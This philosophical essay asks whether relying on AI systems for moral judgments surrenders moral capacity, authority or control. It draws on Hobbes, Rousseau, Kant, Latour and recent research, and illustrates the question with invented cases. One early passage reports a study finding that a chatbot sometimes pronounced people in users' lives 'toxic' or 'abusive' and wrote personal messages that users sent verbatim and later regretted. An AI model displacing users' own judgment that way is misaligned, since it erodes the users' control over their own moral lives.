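# Does extending human moral capacity through machines surrender moral power to them?

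## What does it mean to extend or surrender moral power?

People have always had help deciding what is right. They consult priests, lawyers and friends, write rules, and appoint trustees to act when they cannot. AI systems now do some of this work. Someone can ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague for cheating. A government office can use software to read and decide on ten thousand requests for help, far more than one official could read with care. Does relying on a machine in this way make a person more capable morally, or does she hand over something she ought to keep? Philosophers have argued about this under names such as autonomy, delegation and deference, and psychologists have begun to run experiments on it.

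In roughly 6% of the conversations analyzed in Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), people asked the chatbot Claude what they should do in their own lives. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and removed repeat users, which left about 639,000. Health, careers, relationships and money made up about three quarters of the requests for guidance. Ethics was a separate category outside the top four, but the researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so this ranking is a poor measure of how often moral questions come up. A question about forgiving a relative, for example, would presumably be filed under relationships. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude sometimes went beyond advice. In a small minority of conversations, it pronounced people in the user's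 life "toxic" or "abusive", or wrote personal messages that users seem to have sent word for word.

Nobody thinks a shopkeeper who adds up the takings on a calculator has handed her business over to it. She chose the sum, knows what the answer is for, and would notice an absurd total. A machine that identified which of her wholesalers mistreat their workers would seem to help her in much the same way, by letting her act on a concern she already has. Suppose instead that a man lets his brother-in-law decide everything for him, including where he works, whom he forgives and what he gives to charity. Even if the decisions were excellent, most people would say he had given something up, and they would still say so if the brother-in-law became even wiser.

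The philosopher Robert Howell (2012) begins *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* with his dependence on a map application in New York, which he calls "a perfectly reasonable way to get around". He then imagines a second application, Google Morals, which answers moral questions just as readily. The user does the same thing with both, typing a question, reading the answer and acting on it. Yet relying on Google Morals seems more troubling, and it is hard to say why without some account of what the user might be losing.

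Susienka argues that outsourcing high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity, even if the system always reaches the conclusion a human expert would have reached. She considers cases in which somebody already owes the decision to somebody else, as a judge or a doctor does. De Mul (2010) is more hopeful, arguing in *Moral Machines* that outsourcing moral agency to machines does not necessarily undermine people's moral autonomy and might enhance it. The two claims may not conflict. A judge could become better at seeing what justice requires with a machine's help, and still fail the defendant by letting the machine pass sentence.

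### Capacity, authority and control

Moral agency is the status of a being that can act on moral reasons and that others can rightly hold responsible for what it does. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen et al., 2025) adapts three conditions for this status. A moral agent must be capable of making free choices, able to deliberate about what it ought to do in light of moral reasons, and both motivated and able to act on that deliberation. Whether any machine could meet these conditions is disputed. For people, the paper treats the status as all or nothing, but the abilities it requires can be more or less reliable and can work in a wider or narrower range of situations. A man who gets somewhat worse at noticing when he has hurt his friends is still a moral agent, and his friends will still blame him.

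The loss people fear from machines is usually less than the loss of moral agency itself. "Moral power" is a natural name for what they fear losing, but the phrase can mean at least three things.

*Moral capacity* is the ability to notice what matters morally, reason about it and act on the result. The political philosopher John Rawls's "two moral powers" are capacities in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes them as the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of one's own good. *Moral authority* is the standing to decide a moral matter, for oneself or others. *Control* is effective influence over what is actually decided and done.

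When a father is dying, the retired nurse next door may see exactly what his family ought to do. She has the moral capacity, but the decision is not hers. The eldest son may have the legal standing to decide but be too distraught to think. If a doctor goes ahead without asking either of them, the doctor has control.

Older discussions of autonomy, or self-government, contain much the same division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), the philosopher Joel Feinberg found four meanings of the word: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of governing oneself, a personal ideal, and a set of rights expressing one's sovereignty over oneself. Apart from the ideal, these correspond fairly well to capacity, control and authority. The fit is imperfect because Feinberg's meanings concern governing one's own life, while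 many moral decisions concern other people's lives.

To surrender moral power, then, is to lose capacity, authority or control in a moral matter, whether or not a machine gains what the person has lost. Capacity can disappear without passing to anyone else, as when a woman forgets how to comfort the bereaved.

A person can also lose control while keeping her capacity and authority. Sharma and colleagues describe someone who values a forest, understands that a building project would destroy it, and is short of time. She asks an AI system to draft her comment for the public consultation. If the draft misstates her position and she submits it anyway, the planners do not receive her view, even though her values and her understanding of the facts are intact and she could have written a faithful comment herself. Sharma and colleagues count this as disempowerment because they define it by what happens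 to people, not by their underlying abilities. By the same standard, some losses of ability are not disempowerment. A sailor who can no longer steer by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less able to live by his values, though he has lost a skill.

### Offloading, delegation and deference

The manager of a care home might use outside help in several ways. She keeps a written list of the residents whom a new meal schedule would upset, because she would otherwise forget some of them. This is offloading, which means having something outside the head do part of the work of thinking. She has her deputy hand out the staff hardship fund. This is delegation, which means entrusting a task or decision to another who carries it out on one's behalf. The manager is the principal, the person on whose behalf the delegate acts. Her deputy also thinks it would be wrong to move a certain resident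 to a smaller room, and she comes to believe it for that reason, although she cannot see why it would be wrong. This is deference, which means accepting a judgment because another made it.

She could do any one of these without the others. If she leaves the hardship fund to her deputy while thinking several of his awards mistaken, she delegates without deferring. She defers to the resident without delegating to him, because she still makes the decision about the room and will carry it out, but she bases it on his judgment.

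Of these terms, engineers have defined delegation most carefully, since software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) increasingly pass work to one another. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating means assigning responsibility and authority as well as dividing up a job, so whoever delegates has to settle who will account for the outcome. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines delegation as a transfer in which a principal hands over "a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act" and keeps the authority that the mandate records. The delegate may delegate in turn, but authority must stay contained at each step. On this definition, delegation always transfers some control but never all the authority, so a transfer without bounds would not count as delegation.

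How far the transfer could go is an open question. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that people would have to trust agents with moral decisions if those agents had full autonomy to set their own sub-goals. They add that people may never choose to allow this, because present agents are "severely lacking" in the ability to make such decisions. The studies they cite for that judgment date from 2020 to 2023, so it is weak evidence about 2026 systems.

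Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish offloading, such as using a calculator, from "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI system's answer as her own with hardly any scrutiny. They inferred surrender from scores on reasoning puzzles, which rose when the assistant was right and fell when the experimenters had rigged it to be wrong. But a rigged calculator would probably have a similar effect on schoolchildren's scores, so scores alone cannot separate surrender from sensible reliance on a tool that usually works. Cognitive surrender is also narrower than surrender as defined above, because someone who accepts one answer without scrutiny may keep her ability to reason, her standing to decide and her power to change her mind later. Deference is also not bad in itself. Sharma and colleagues point out that children properly defer to their parents,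 and that adults sometimes choose to cede authority to someone else.

### Four combinations

A person's moral capacity may rise or fall, and in either case the machine's control over what she does may rise or stay the same. Moral power is therefore not a fixed quantity, where whatever the machine gains the person must lose.

Telakivi and colleagues invented a set of characters who help illustrate the possibilities. Each uses an AI-extender, an AI device so closely coupled to its user that it performs part of the user's own thinking. The characters are sorted below by capacity and control, which is not quite the paper's own question.

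| | Machine's control stays put | Machine's control rises |
|---|---|---|
| Person's capacity rises | Riku and the helmet that reads emotions | Lisa and the motivation pump |
| Person's capacity falls | Sari, once she ignores her moral enhancer | Reko and the cognitive assistant |

Riku wants to respond to other people's feelings but cannot read them, and he often doesn't notice when he has upset someone. His helmet detects emotion in faces, movements and tone of voice. He learns to consider that information, and he still decides for himself what to do.

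Lisa suffers from depression. She knows what she ought to do but cannot get herself to start. Her device tracks her moods, recommends when to act, and injects chemicals that strengthen her motivation at critical moments. She can now act on her moral reasons, but the device has a good deal of influence over when she acts and how motivated she feels. The paper counts her as a success, but it cautions that motivation is harder to supply safely than information and questions whether even its successful users control their devices.

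People who worry about surrendering moral power to machines usually have in mind someone like Reko, a busy father who installs an assistant to plan his days. It schedules his tasks, suggests replies to his friends and sometimes advises him to drop a commitment. After a while, his choices come from the device and he no longer feels in charge of them.

Sari, tired of the effort of being good, buys a "moral enhancer" and lets it make the demanding decisions. At first she does the right things with less strain. Then its prompts stop feeling like her own reasons, and she loses the motivation to act on them. Suppose she then ignores them, which goes a step beyond the paper. Her moral capacity would have fallen, because she no longer cares as she did, but the machine would control nothing.

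These thought experiments about hypothetical devices show that the combinations are possible, but not how common each is. They also leave it unclear how to measure capacity. The same paper describes a taxi driver who navigates the city very well with an app but could hardly do so without it. Her capacity has risen if the app counts as part of her, and fallen if it does not.

### Four cases

Four further cases, also invented, are closer to what existing AI systems can do or to what people might soon ask of them.

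Ana runs a clothing firm that buys from several hundred distant suppliers. She wrote a page of principles: no child labour, no confiscated passports, wages paid on time. An AI system reads inspection reports and local news in languages she does not know, and flags suppliers that seem to break her rules. She decides whether to drop them. Nobody was checking most of these factories before she had the system, so any control it has gained over her buying is not control she was exercising. But her principles do not specify whether wages paid nine days late are "on time", and the system has to treat them one way or the other.

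Ben has not spoken to his brother since a quarrel over money. He asks a chatbot whether to forgive him, gets a yes and a draft message, and sends the draft unchanged. He has deferred to the chatbot on whether to forgive and delegated the wording to it. Nobody else had the standing to forgive on his behalf, and he sent the message himself, but it is less clear whether he has forgiven his brother. Sharma and colleagues found that some users regretted sending such messages and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me".

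A benefits office lets a system decide hardship claims. Staff can overrule it, but they have little time to review its decisions. This case differs from Ana's and Ben's because the people affected by the decisions did not choose the system. The office has legal authority over them, and a claimant might reasonably think that it owes her a decision by a person, which is Susienka's complaint. A wrong refusal may also be hard to undo, because a family may have lost its home by the time staff reinstate the payment.

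The last case is a founder who leaves her fortune to a charitable trust, with instructions that an AI system run it for fifty years according to a statement of her values. She will be dead for most of that time. A living principal can notice that her delegate has misunderstood her, explain what she meant, or take the job back. After the founder dies, the system will have only her statement, which it will have to apply to kinds of need she never imagined. Tomašev and colleagues' examples of long-running delegated tasks take days or weeks.

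## Can moral agency or authority be transferred?

Moral agency is a status that people have because of what they can do, so nobody can transfer it to someone else. A woman who took a drug that destroyed her ability to reason would stop being a moral agent, but no one would receive what she had lost. Authority, however, can be transferred, and people often give others the right to decide for them, as when they hire lawyers, elect representatives or name guardians for their children. Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant disagreed about how much of this right a person can give away and whether she can do so permanently. They were thinking of kings and priests, but much of what they wrote concerns the person who hands over a decision, so it applies fairly well to machines.

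### Owning what another does

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), explains authority using terms from the theatre. An actor speaks or acts for someone else, and the author is the person who owns the actor's words and deeds. Authority is the right to do an act, which the author can license the actor to exercise. If a merchant commissions his clerk to buy a ship and the clerk signs the contract, the merchant owes the price as fully as if he had signed it himself. But if the clerk buys a second ship on his own initiative, the merchant need not pay for it, because the commission didn't cover it, and a seller who never asked about the commission is responsible for his own loss. Quentin Skinner (2007) notes in *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* that the earlier versions of Hobbes's political theory contain no counterpart to this analysis.

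The merchant has lost nothing by the arrangement, since he can now buy ships in two ports at once and every purchase within the commission is his. But Hobbes built a theory of government on the same idea, and there it looks much less harmless. He imagines people founding a state by each saying to the others, "I Authorise and give up my Right of Governing my selfe". The merchant authorised his clerk without giving up any right to govern himself, but Hobbes's subjects give up that right too. They submit their judgments to the sovereign's, and they cannot change their minds later, because they have all agreed to own whatever he does. Even a man he kills for trying to depose him counts as the author of his own punishment. The sovereign also cannot forfeit his power by breaking an agreement with his subjects, because he made none with them.

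A subject in Hobbes's state must therefore own acts that he can neither choose nor stop. Someone who told an AI system to do whatever it judged best, and promised to stand by the results, would take on a smaller version of this obligation, though she could presumably still switch the system off. Ana, the clothing buyer with her page of principles, is closer to the merchant. But a limited commission protects her only if someone can tell when the system has exceeded it, and her rule about paying wages on time was too vague for that.

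Rousseau, in *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), denied that a people could do what Hobbes described. Power may pass to someone else, he wrote, "but not the will". A ruler can command the army and spend the taxes on the people's behalf, but he cannot will for them. His will may agree with the common good on some point, but because individuals tend to be partial, that agreement could last only by luck. Rousseau thought a people could say that it wants what its ruler wants now, but not that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow, because it is absurd for a will to bind itself for the future. He concluded that a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people.

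Yet anyone who makes a promise binds himself for the future. A man who promises on Monday to drive his neighbour to hospital on Friday limits what he may do on Friday, and there is nothing absurd about that. But he knew on Monday what he would have to do, and he did not promise to want to do it. A promise to obey the neighbour for life would be closer to what Rousseau rejected, and it is much less clear that anyone could owe that. Rousseau was writing about a whole people and its common good, so his argument applies to one person only by analogy. The analogy fits a founder who leaves her fortune to a trust run by an AI system. She can arrange for the system to decide in year forty, but she cannot truthfully say now that she wills whatever it will decide.

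### A conscience for hire

Kant was more concerned with what dependence does to people than with the right to decide. In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), he describes a condition he calls minority, after the legal position of a child, in which people cannot use their own understanding without direction from someone else. He blames adults for their minority when they could think for themselves but lack the courage or resolution. He writes that it is comfortable to leave one's understanding to a book and one's diet to a doctor, and to pay for "a spiritual advisor who has a conscience for me".

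*Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter written for the *Oxford Handbook of Kant*, says it is too drastic to imply that relying on experts such as doctors is always wrong, since it makes sense to pay them for their knowledge. The chapter describes the conscience example as more persuasive. Many people also find it persuasive, though philosophers who write on moral testimony dispute why.

The chapter also separates two conditions that Kant's essay treats as one. The first is adopting another person's conclusions without seeing the reasons for them, like a toddler in a baby walker who isn't really walking because the frame holds him up. The second is reasoning well while letting someone else guide the reasoning, like a toddler in leading strings who does walk but is steered by an adult behind him. Chatbot users could be in either position. Someone who asks for a verdict and adopts it is in the first.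 Someone who spends an hour arguing a question through with a chatbot may feel very independent but still be in the second, because the chatbot chooses which considerations to raise.

Kant accepted that some roles require obedience. An officer on duty must follow orders, and a clergyman must teach the creed of the church that employs him because he speaks on its behalf. Both remain free to publish their criticisms, and a clergyman who found the creed contrary to true religion would have to resign. They act on other people's decisions but still judge those decisions for themselves, whereas the adviser's client has stopped judging.

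### How people appoint delegates

When the manager of a care home tells her deputy, "From now on, you decide who gets the hardship fund," he gains the right to spend money he previously had no right to touch, even though she has given him no new skill and he can't yet get into the safe. The philosopher Joseph Raz explained such changes with the idea of a normative power, which is a power to change what people are obliged, permitted or entitled to do. A host uses this kind of power when he tells a guest to leave, because the guest no longer has permission to stay, even if the door is open. Locking the guest out would instead physically prevent him from entering.

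In *Normative powers*, Pruss (2022) notes that for Raz the change made by exercising a normative power comes about "normatively" and not "causally", and offers a way to understand the contrast. When a woman says "I promise" in the right context, her saying it is part of what her being obliged consists in, rather than a cause of the obligation. Many philosophers hold that exercising such a power requires communicating a suitable intention. *Normative powers without conventions* defends this view and argues that the power need not depend on any established social practice.

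If appointing a delegate is an exercise of a normative power, then the manager has used her authority, and she keeps it as long as she can cancel the appointment. She cannot confer authority she lacks, so she could not authorise the deputy to forgive a resident's daughter on the resident's behalf. Because people sometimes appoint deputies with poor judgment, the appointment alone does not show that anyone should do as the deputy says. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, treats that as the separate problem of how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to another's.

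People often come to rely on a machine without appointing it to any role. Suppose the staff of the benefits office used to read every refusal that their system proposed. Then the caseload doubled, and after some months they were approving refusals without reading them. Nobody announced or even intended that the system should decide. The staff exercised no normative power, so they kept their authority, but control moved to the system. A rule against delegating such decisions might not have stopped them, since no one decided to delegate.

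### When the principal cannot judge when to revoke

A principal who delegates a decision, as the merchant did, keeps the right to take it back. If she gives up that right too, as Hobbes's subjects did, she alienates her authority. Kant applies the same distinction to judgment. He says a person may postpone for a while working out for himself something he ought to know, but renouncing it altogether would "violate the sacred right of humanity". He holds that if a church synod bound its members and their successors by oath to an unalterable creed, the contract would be void even if the highest power in the state ratified it. A provisional creed might be acceptable for a short, fixed period, as long as people stayed free to publish objections to it.

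The right to revoke does little for someone who cannot tell when to use it. By this standard, relying on an AI system looks harmless even for such a person, because the chatbot's user can still close the window and the benefits office can still cancel its contract. Kant himself says that a person whose guardians have always led him is "really unable for the time being" to use his own understanding, because they never let him try. They can keep him without forbidding him to leave, by showing him how dangerous it would be to walk alone, and after a fall or two he will usually agree.

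Rousseau adds that a ruler's commands may pass for the people's will when the people are silent, but only if they are free to oppose him. It seems natural to add that they must know what he has done, since their silence is otherwise no evidence of consent. Ana sees only the suppliers that her system flags, so we can't infer from her silence about the several hundred others whether she would have approved of them.

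A principal can also keep the ability to judge but stop using it. *Kant on Enlightenment* retells a story from Kant's later lectures on anthropology about a scholar who left all domestic matters to his wife. When a servant screamed that a room was on fire, he replied that such things were his wife's concern, although he could have taken back responsibility for them at any moment.

A principal needs to keep enough judgment to check the delegate's work, but she need not be able to do it herself. A patient who could never operate on her own knee will notice if it is worse a year later. Ana cannot read the inspection reports, but she can pay a translator to check twenty suppliers that the system cleared. Moral advice is harder to check. If an adviser has gradually made a man harsher towards his children, he may look back and conclude that the harshness was right, by standards he learned from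 the adviser. The right to revoke helps people in his position least, because the delegate has changed the judgment they would use to decide whether to revoke. He might ask an old friend to tell him when he has changed for the worse, which could work well if he still trusts the friend's judgment over the adviser's.

Revocability is not always necessary either. Karpova (2025), in *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility*, writes that delegation is ethically permissible because the delegator retains control, oversight and accountability. That is too strict. In many countries, a woman in the early stages of dementia can sign a document letting her daughter make decisions about her care once she no longer can. When the arrangement takes effect, the mother will have neither control nor oversight, yet most people would call her decision sensible. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the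 mast and ignore any order to release him, because being able to take back his decision would have defeated its purpose.

Ulysses, though, knew what he was protecting himself against and roughly how long it would last. The daughter answers to a court, which can remove her if she abuses her position. The founder's trust has neither feature unless she builds one in. Hobbes suggests another check. He writes that children and people who have lost their reason can have guardians, but are not authors of what their guardians do unless they recover their reason and judge those actions reasonable. Once past the Sirens, Ulysses could approve of what his crew had done. The woman with dementia will probably never be able to make that judgment, and the harsh father's judgment would be worth very little, because his adviser taught him what to count as reasonable.

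### Whether a machine can hold what people hand over

Each decision in these examples is transferred to a person. Hobbes does discuss inanimate things, but as things that people represent. A human overseer can represent a hospital or a bridge, but his authority comes from its owner or governor because the thing itself cannot authorise him. Hobbes does not ask whether an inanimate thing could represent a person. One argument that a machine cannot really take over a moral decision is that it lacks the status needed to make one.

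Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, build up to moral agency from simpler kinds. A bacterium that swims towards food is a basic agent, since it adjusts what it does in order to survive. An autonomous agent also sets its own goals, chooses among worthwhile options and can revise the values it chooses by. A moral agent can recognise moral requirements and deserve blame for failing to meet them. A bear cannot recognise such requirements, so nobody blames it for stealing food from campers. Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI systems lack all three kinds of agency, even the bacterium's. Designers fix what the systems optimise, and the systems cannot critically examine the values that training gave them. They compare the systems in this respect to people whose values come from severe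 oppression.

The work they cite against basic agency in language models dates mostly from 2023 and 2024 and describes chatbots that respond to prompts and do not learn as they go. It applies less well to the software agents of 2026, which can change their plans when a step fails. The argument about values is stronger, because a system could become far more capable and still be unable to question what it was trained to pursue. But people also get most of their values from others, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that people can step back and revise their values while machines cannot. If a system wrote an insightful criticism of its own training, observers would probably disagree about whether it had reflected or only produced text that resembles reflection.

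In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended a much broader view. As Formosa and colleagues describe it, an agent must interact with its environment, operate without constant outside direction, and change its behaviour through experience. None of these conditions requires beliefs, feelings or intentions. Floridi and Sanders would extend moral agency to animals, legal entities and even ecological systems, so AI systems could qualify too. Formosa and colleagues start from the same three conditions but conclude that present AI systems are not moral agents, because they set stricter standards for autonomy and adaptability.

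Part of this dispute is about what "moral agent" means. In the broad sense, a river system might be a moral agent, even though nobody would morally blame it for a flood. Moral agency as defined here includes being a fit target for blame, and a machine could meet the three conditions without being one.

In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, so an AI system could have it in principle. But she holds that it does require mental states, which existing systems lack. On her account, these systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so they cannot act intentionally, and they show only minimal moral competence. Formosa and colleagues also leave open the possibility that future systems without consciousness could have a limited form of moral agency. They and Semler agree about present systems and disagree mainly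 about how confident to be that consciousness is unnecessary.

If they are right, no moral agent receives the decisions that people now hand to machines, but the machines may still receive something. Suppose two sisters both want their late mother's piano and agree to toss a coin for it. The coin lands heads, and the elder sister is now entitled to the piano. She is entitled to it because the sisters used their own authority to let the toss decide, and the coin has acquired none. A benefits office can do much the same by adopting a rule that a system's output counts as the office's decision. A refusal then changes what a family is entitled to, although the system has no right to decide anything. The system does have control, and unlike a fair coin, it can favour some kinds of claimant over others in thousands of cases.

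### Losing what no machine gains

Semler thinks that the absence of a moral agent can itself make delegation wrong. In Semler's example, an executive named Camilla has to dismiss one of two employees. There is a right answer, but it would take time to find, and company policy lets her pass the decision on. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager or use an AI system. Semler stipulates that the system is as reliable as the assistant manager and can supply good reasons for its choice, but still argues that Camilla does wrong to use it. On Semler's view, the choice ought to be a moral action, which the assistant manager would perform, whereas the system would only produce behaviour, as the wind does.

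Semler considers Fabiana, who loses her job and thinks the choice was mistaken. A person who wronged her would owe her something, such as an apology or compensation, but a system that is not a moral agent can harm her but cannot wrong her. One objection is that this is better for Fabiana, who at least avoids being wronged. Semler replies that if nobody can violate Fabiana's right to a fair decision, nobody can respect it either. When a whole firm collapses and everyone loses their jobs, no one has disregarded anyone's rights, whereas Camilla's firm singled Fabiana out.

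Semler thinks that saying Camilla wronged Fabiana misidentifies the wrong, because Camilla would be responsible for outsourcing the decision, while Fabiana's complaint is that she was the wrong person to dismiss. On Hobbes's account, however, if the system acted within its commission, the dismissal is Camilla's own act, and Fabiana can tell her, "You fired me unfairly." That seems right about whom Fabiana should complain to, but it does not fully answer Semler's concern, because no person ever weighed Fabiana's record against her colleague's.

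Semler allows exceptions to her conclusion. She sees nothing wrong in letting an AI calendar schedule meetings, although whom to meet first can be a moral question. The person affected may also waive their claim to a human decision. Some rare, tragic choices, in which every option involves wrongdoing, may be better left to a machine.

The rest of her argument is about the people who delegate. She imagines AI systems that are not moral agents but become so reliable that people leave all their moral decisions to them. People would still set up the systems and might even accept full responsibility for the results, but they would perform very few other moral actions. She calls this "Moral Shrinking" and thinks it would leave the world worse than it is now, because moral action is valuable for its own sake. Someone who cares only about outcomes would reject that premise, and might well prefer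 that world if its decisions were better. She also gives reasons that such a person could accept, including loss of moral skill and growing isolation from other people.

Moral Shrinking matters here because no machine in the story gains moral agency. People can surrender moral power to machines even if machines cannot be moral agents. Kant's list of comforts begins with a book. A book is not an agent and has no will or right over its reader, but a man who lets it do all his understanding for him has still stopped thinking. People can also surrender moral power to a full moral agent. The man who let his brother-in-law decide everything gave up control of his life in this way.

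### Delegating to something that cannot refuse

Another argument accepts that people can hand tasks to machines but denies that responsibility goes with them. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a car factory that runs without human help, except that somebody must press a button to start each production cycle. One day a part is missing, so the robots adapt the design, build a substitute from other components and produce a working car that differs significantly from the blueprint. Calderonio says the robots did not decide to do this, because they only executed a program that had the ability to adapt built into it. A man woken by an alarm clock can choose to stay in bed, but once someone has pressed the factory's button, the robots must go on until they finish the car or fail.

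Calderonio concludes from this that a person who delegates a task to a program remains responsible for it. When one person delegates a task to another, the second person normally accepts it and takes on both the power to carry it out and responsibility for doing so. Calderonio makes an exception for a delegate who acts under compulsion, since he never willingly took the task on. A program is always in something like that position because it cannot accept or decline, so delegating to it is a unilateral act. On this view, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person is responsible, because he chose to activate it and could have foreseen that it might make mistakes.

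Some AI systems refuse requests, which appears to count against the argument. Calderonio replies that any refusal by a program expresses the will of the programmer who provided for it. If so, the person who presses the button does not determine everything that happens afterwards, and the programmer may share the responsibility. The contrast with human delegates also seems overstated, because a delegate's acceptance does not always release the principal. Hobbes's merchant owes for the ship even though his clerk took the job willingly.

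The argument is more convincing as a reason not to excuse the commander than as reassurance about control. Calderonio writes that human control over the machine persists in the single act of starting it. But starting a machine may give a person very little influence over what it then does. The man at the factory chose to have a car built but had no say in what the robots did about the missing part. If Calderonio is right, the benefits office is responsible for all ten thousand of its system's decisions because it switched the system on, even though it may not have influenced the outcome of any of them.

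## What is delegated when an artefact does moral work?

A pharmacist who keeps the morphine in a locked cupboard does not have to watch her assistants all day. Without the lock, preventing theft would depend on their honesty or her vigilance, yet the lock has no understanding of theft. People gave moral work to objects long before they gave any to software, and some sociologists and philosophers of technology have concluded that morality is partly located in the objects. If they are right, giving moral work to an AI system continues a very old practice, but it would still matter what people hand over and who ends up deciding.

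### A door that closes itself

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, the French anthropologist and philosopher Bruno Latour (1992) describes a research building in Paris where, one freezing February, visitors leave the door open and the heat escapes. The occupants could try to train every visitor to close it. They could hire a porter, but a porter costs money, the job is dull, and even a reliable porter may wander off. Or they could fit an automatic closer, which needs only occasional maintenance. Latour works out what a device does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without the closer, somebody would have to remember to shut the door every time.

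Latour calls this replacement of a large effort by a small one "delegation". He uses the word more loosely than this report does, because his sense does not require a principal. Whoever had the closer fitted is something like the door's principal, but a visitor has entrusted nothing to it.

Before the door had a closer, considerate visitors shut it so that the people inside wouldn't be cold, and careless ones left it open. Now the closer shuts it whoever comes in. The considerate visitors have lost none of their moral capacity, but the room's warmth no longer depends on it.

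People also have to adapt to the closer. A strong spring slams the door, so visitors have to get through quickly and keep their distance from the person in front. Strangers who haven't learned this get bloody noses. Latour borrows the word "prescription" from his colleague Madeleine Akrich for behaviour that a device imposes on people. A hydraulic closer is gentler, but it stores energy from whoever pushes the door open. Latour's grandmother and little nephews were too weak to get in without help, and people with their arms full had trouble too. A porter would presumably have held the door for the grandmother. The occupants wanted to keep the heat in, but the closer also limited who could enter, which none of them had chosen.

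People often get round such rules by wedging the door or disconnecting the closer's arm. Latour's car sounded an alarm until he fastened his seat belt, and one morning, in a bad mood, he held out for twenty seconds before giving in. He then had his mechanic disconnect the sensor. Engineers responded with a belt that fastens itself when the driver shuts the door. "I cannot be bad anymore," Latour writes. He credits his good behaviour to himself, the car, its engineers and the police together, and claims that the total amount of morality in society grows as such devices multiply.

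That is plausible if morality means people doing what they ought to do. If it means acting for moral reasons, the alarm added no morality, since Latour buckled up to stop the noise. The same techniques can serve bad ends. Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018), in *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts*, retell Langdon Winner's account of overpasses on Long Island, which the builders deliberately made too low for buses. Poor people and racial minorities, who mostly relied on buses, could not reach the beaches. On Winner's account, the builders delegated their prejudice to the overpasses, which kept these people out without anyone having to turn a bus away.

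Latour also points out that people can choose how much to leave to the object. To slow traffic, road engineers can post a man with a red flag, put up a sign, or build a speed bump, which the French call a "laid policeman". A driver may slow down for the sign because she cares about the workmen, but she slows down for the bump to save her suspension. Fewer drivers will defy the bump, but it takes some control from every driver, including an ambulance driver who could ignore a sign to save a dying patient.

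### The choice that comes with a scan

The door closer and the speed bump change what people do. In *The Technological Mediation of Morality*, the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that devices also change how people see a situation before they decide anything. He calls both kinds of influence mediation, and his main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy.

When he wrote, Dutch clinics offered pregnant women two routine scans. The first, at ten to twelve weeks, dated the pregnancy and measured the thickness of the fetus's neck to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. The second, at twenty weeks, looked for defects throughout the body. Dutch law allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until the twenty-fourth week.

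An eleven-week fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long and weighs about 30 grams, but on an ultrasound screen it looks as big as a newborn. The image leaves out the mother's body, so the fetus seems to float in space. Parents may learn its sex and start using a name. Verbeek argues that all this encourages them to think of the fetus as a person. The scan also produces measurements and risk figures, which encourage them to think of it as a patient. The mother comes to look like the fetus's environment, and perhaps a dangerous one, which gives other people a reason to monitor how she lives.

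For Verbeek, the most important effect is that the parents have to decide. Couples used to wait for whatever child came. Once a test exists, refusing it is also a decision, and others may think it irresponsible. The neck measurement only estimates a risk. To be certain, the couple would need an amniocentesis, which by Verbeek's figure causes a miscarriage in about one case in 250. Even a couple who only want a due date will find it hard not to look for signs of bad news in the practitioner's face.

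The scan may discourage an abortion by showing parents what looks like a baby, or encourage one by showing a defect. Verbeek cites a Dutch newspaper report from 2006 that the twenty-week scan appeared to have increased abortions for less severe defects such as a harelip. A newspaper report is weak evidence about causes, and much of his account of how parents see the fetus is interpretation. But his main point does not depend on statistics, because parents cannot face a decision about a defect they don't know about.

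It is hard to say what anyone has delegated here. The parents rely on the scanner for some of the looking, but it makes no decisions. They have gained moral capacity, because they can learn something that matters, and authority over something nobody could decide before. They also keep control of the outcome, as far as the law allows. But the clinic's routine and the scanner's design have determined which question they face and how they see it. A person who asks a chatbot whether to put her mother in a care home may be in a similar position. She can reject its advice and still think in terms of "safety" and "burnout" because those were the headings in its reply.

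An artefact can have these effects without anyone intending them. Verbeek's example is the mobile phone, which led young people to make fewer fixed appointments, although its designers did not aim for this. When one person delegates to another, we can ask whether the delegate followed instructions, but that question does not help when the effect was never part of anyone's instructions.

### Objects that help people act well

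The parents Verbeek discusses are competent adults who face a new question because of a device. Magnani (2005), in *Technological Artifacts as Moral Carriers and Mediators*, is more interested in people who already face a moral task and cannot manage it alone, because they lack information or something has weakened their ability to act well. He calls the external objects and structures that help them "moral mediators."

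Magnani arrives at the idea from the study of reasoning. By working on diagrams drawn in the sand, Greek geometers found theorems they could hardly have found in their heads. Magnani thinks moral reasoning also works partly through handling things outside the head, and he speaks of a "morality through doing". For example, people who argue about whether executions comfort the families of murder victims can look at interviews and statistics instead of guessing. A bakery hands out numbered tickets so that customers get served in order. The authorities can move a child abused by their parents to a safe home, where the child can recover and rebuild moral perceptions that the abuse damaged. People with addictions move into group homes for treatment and support.

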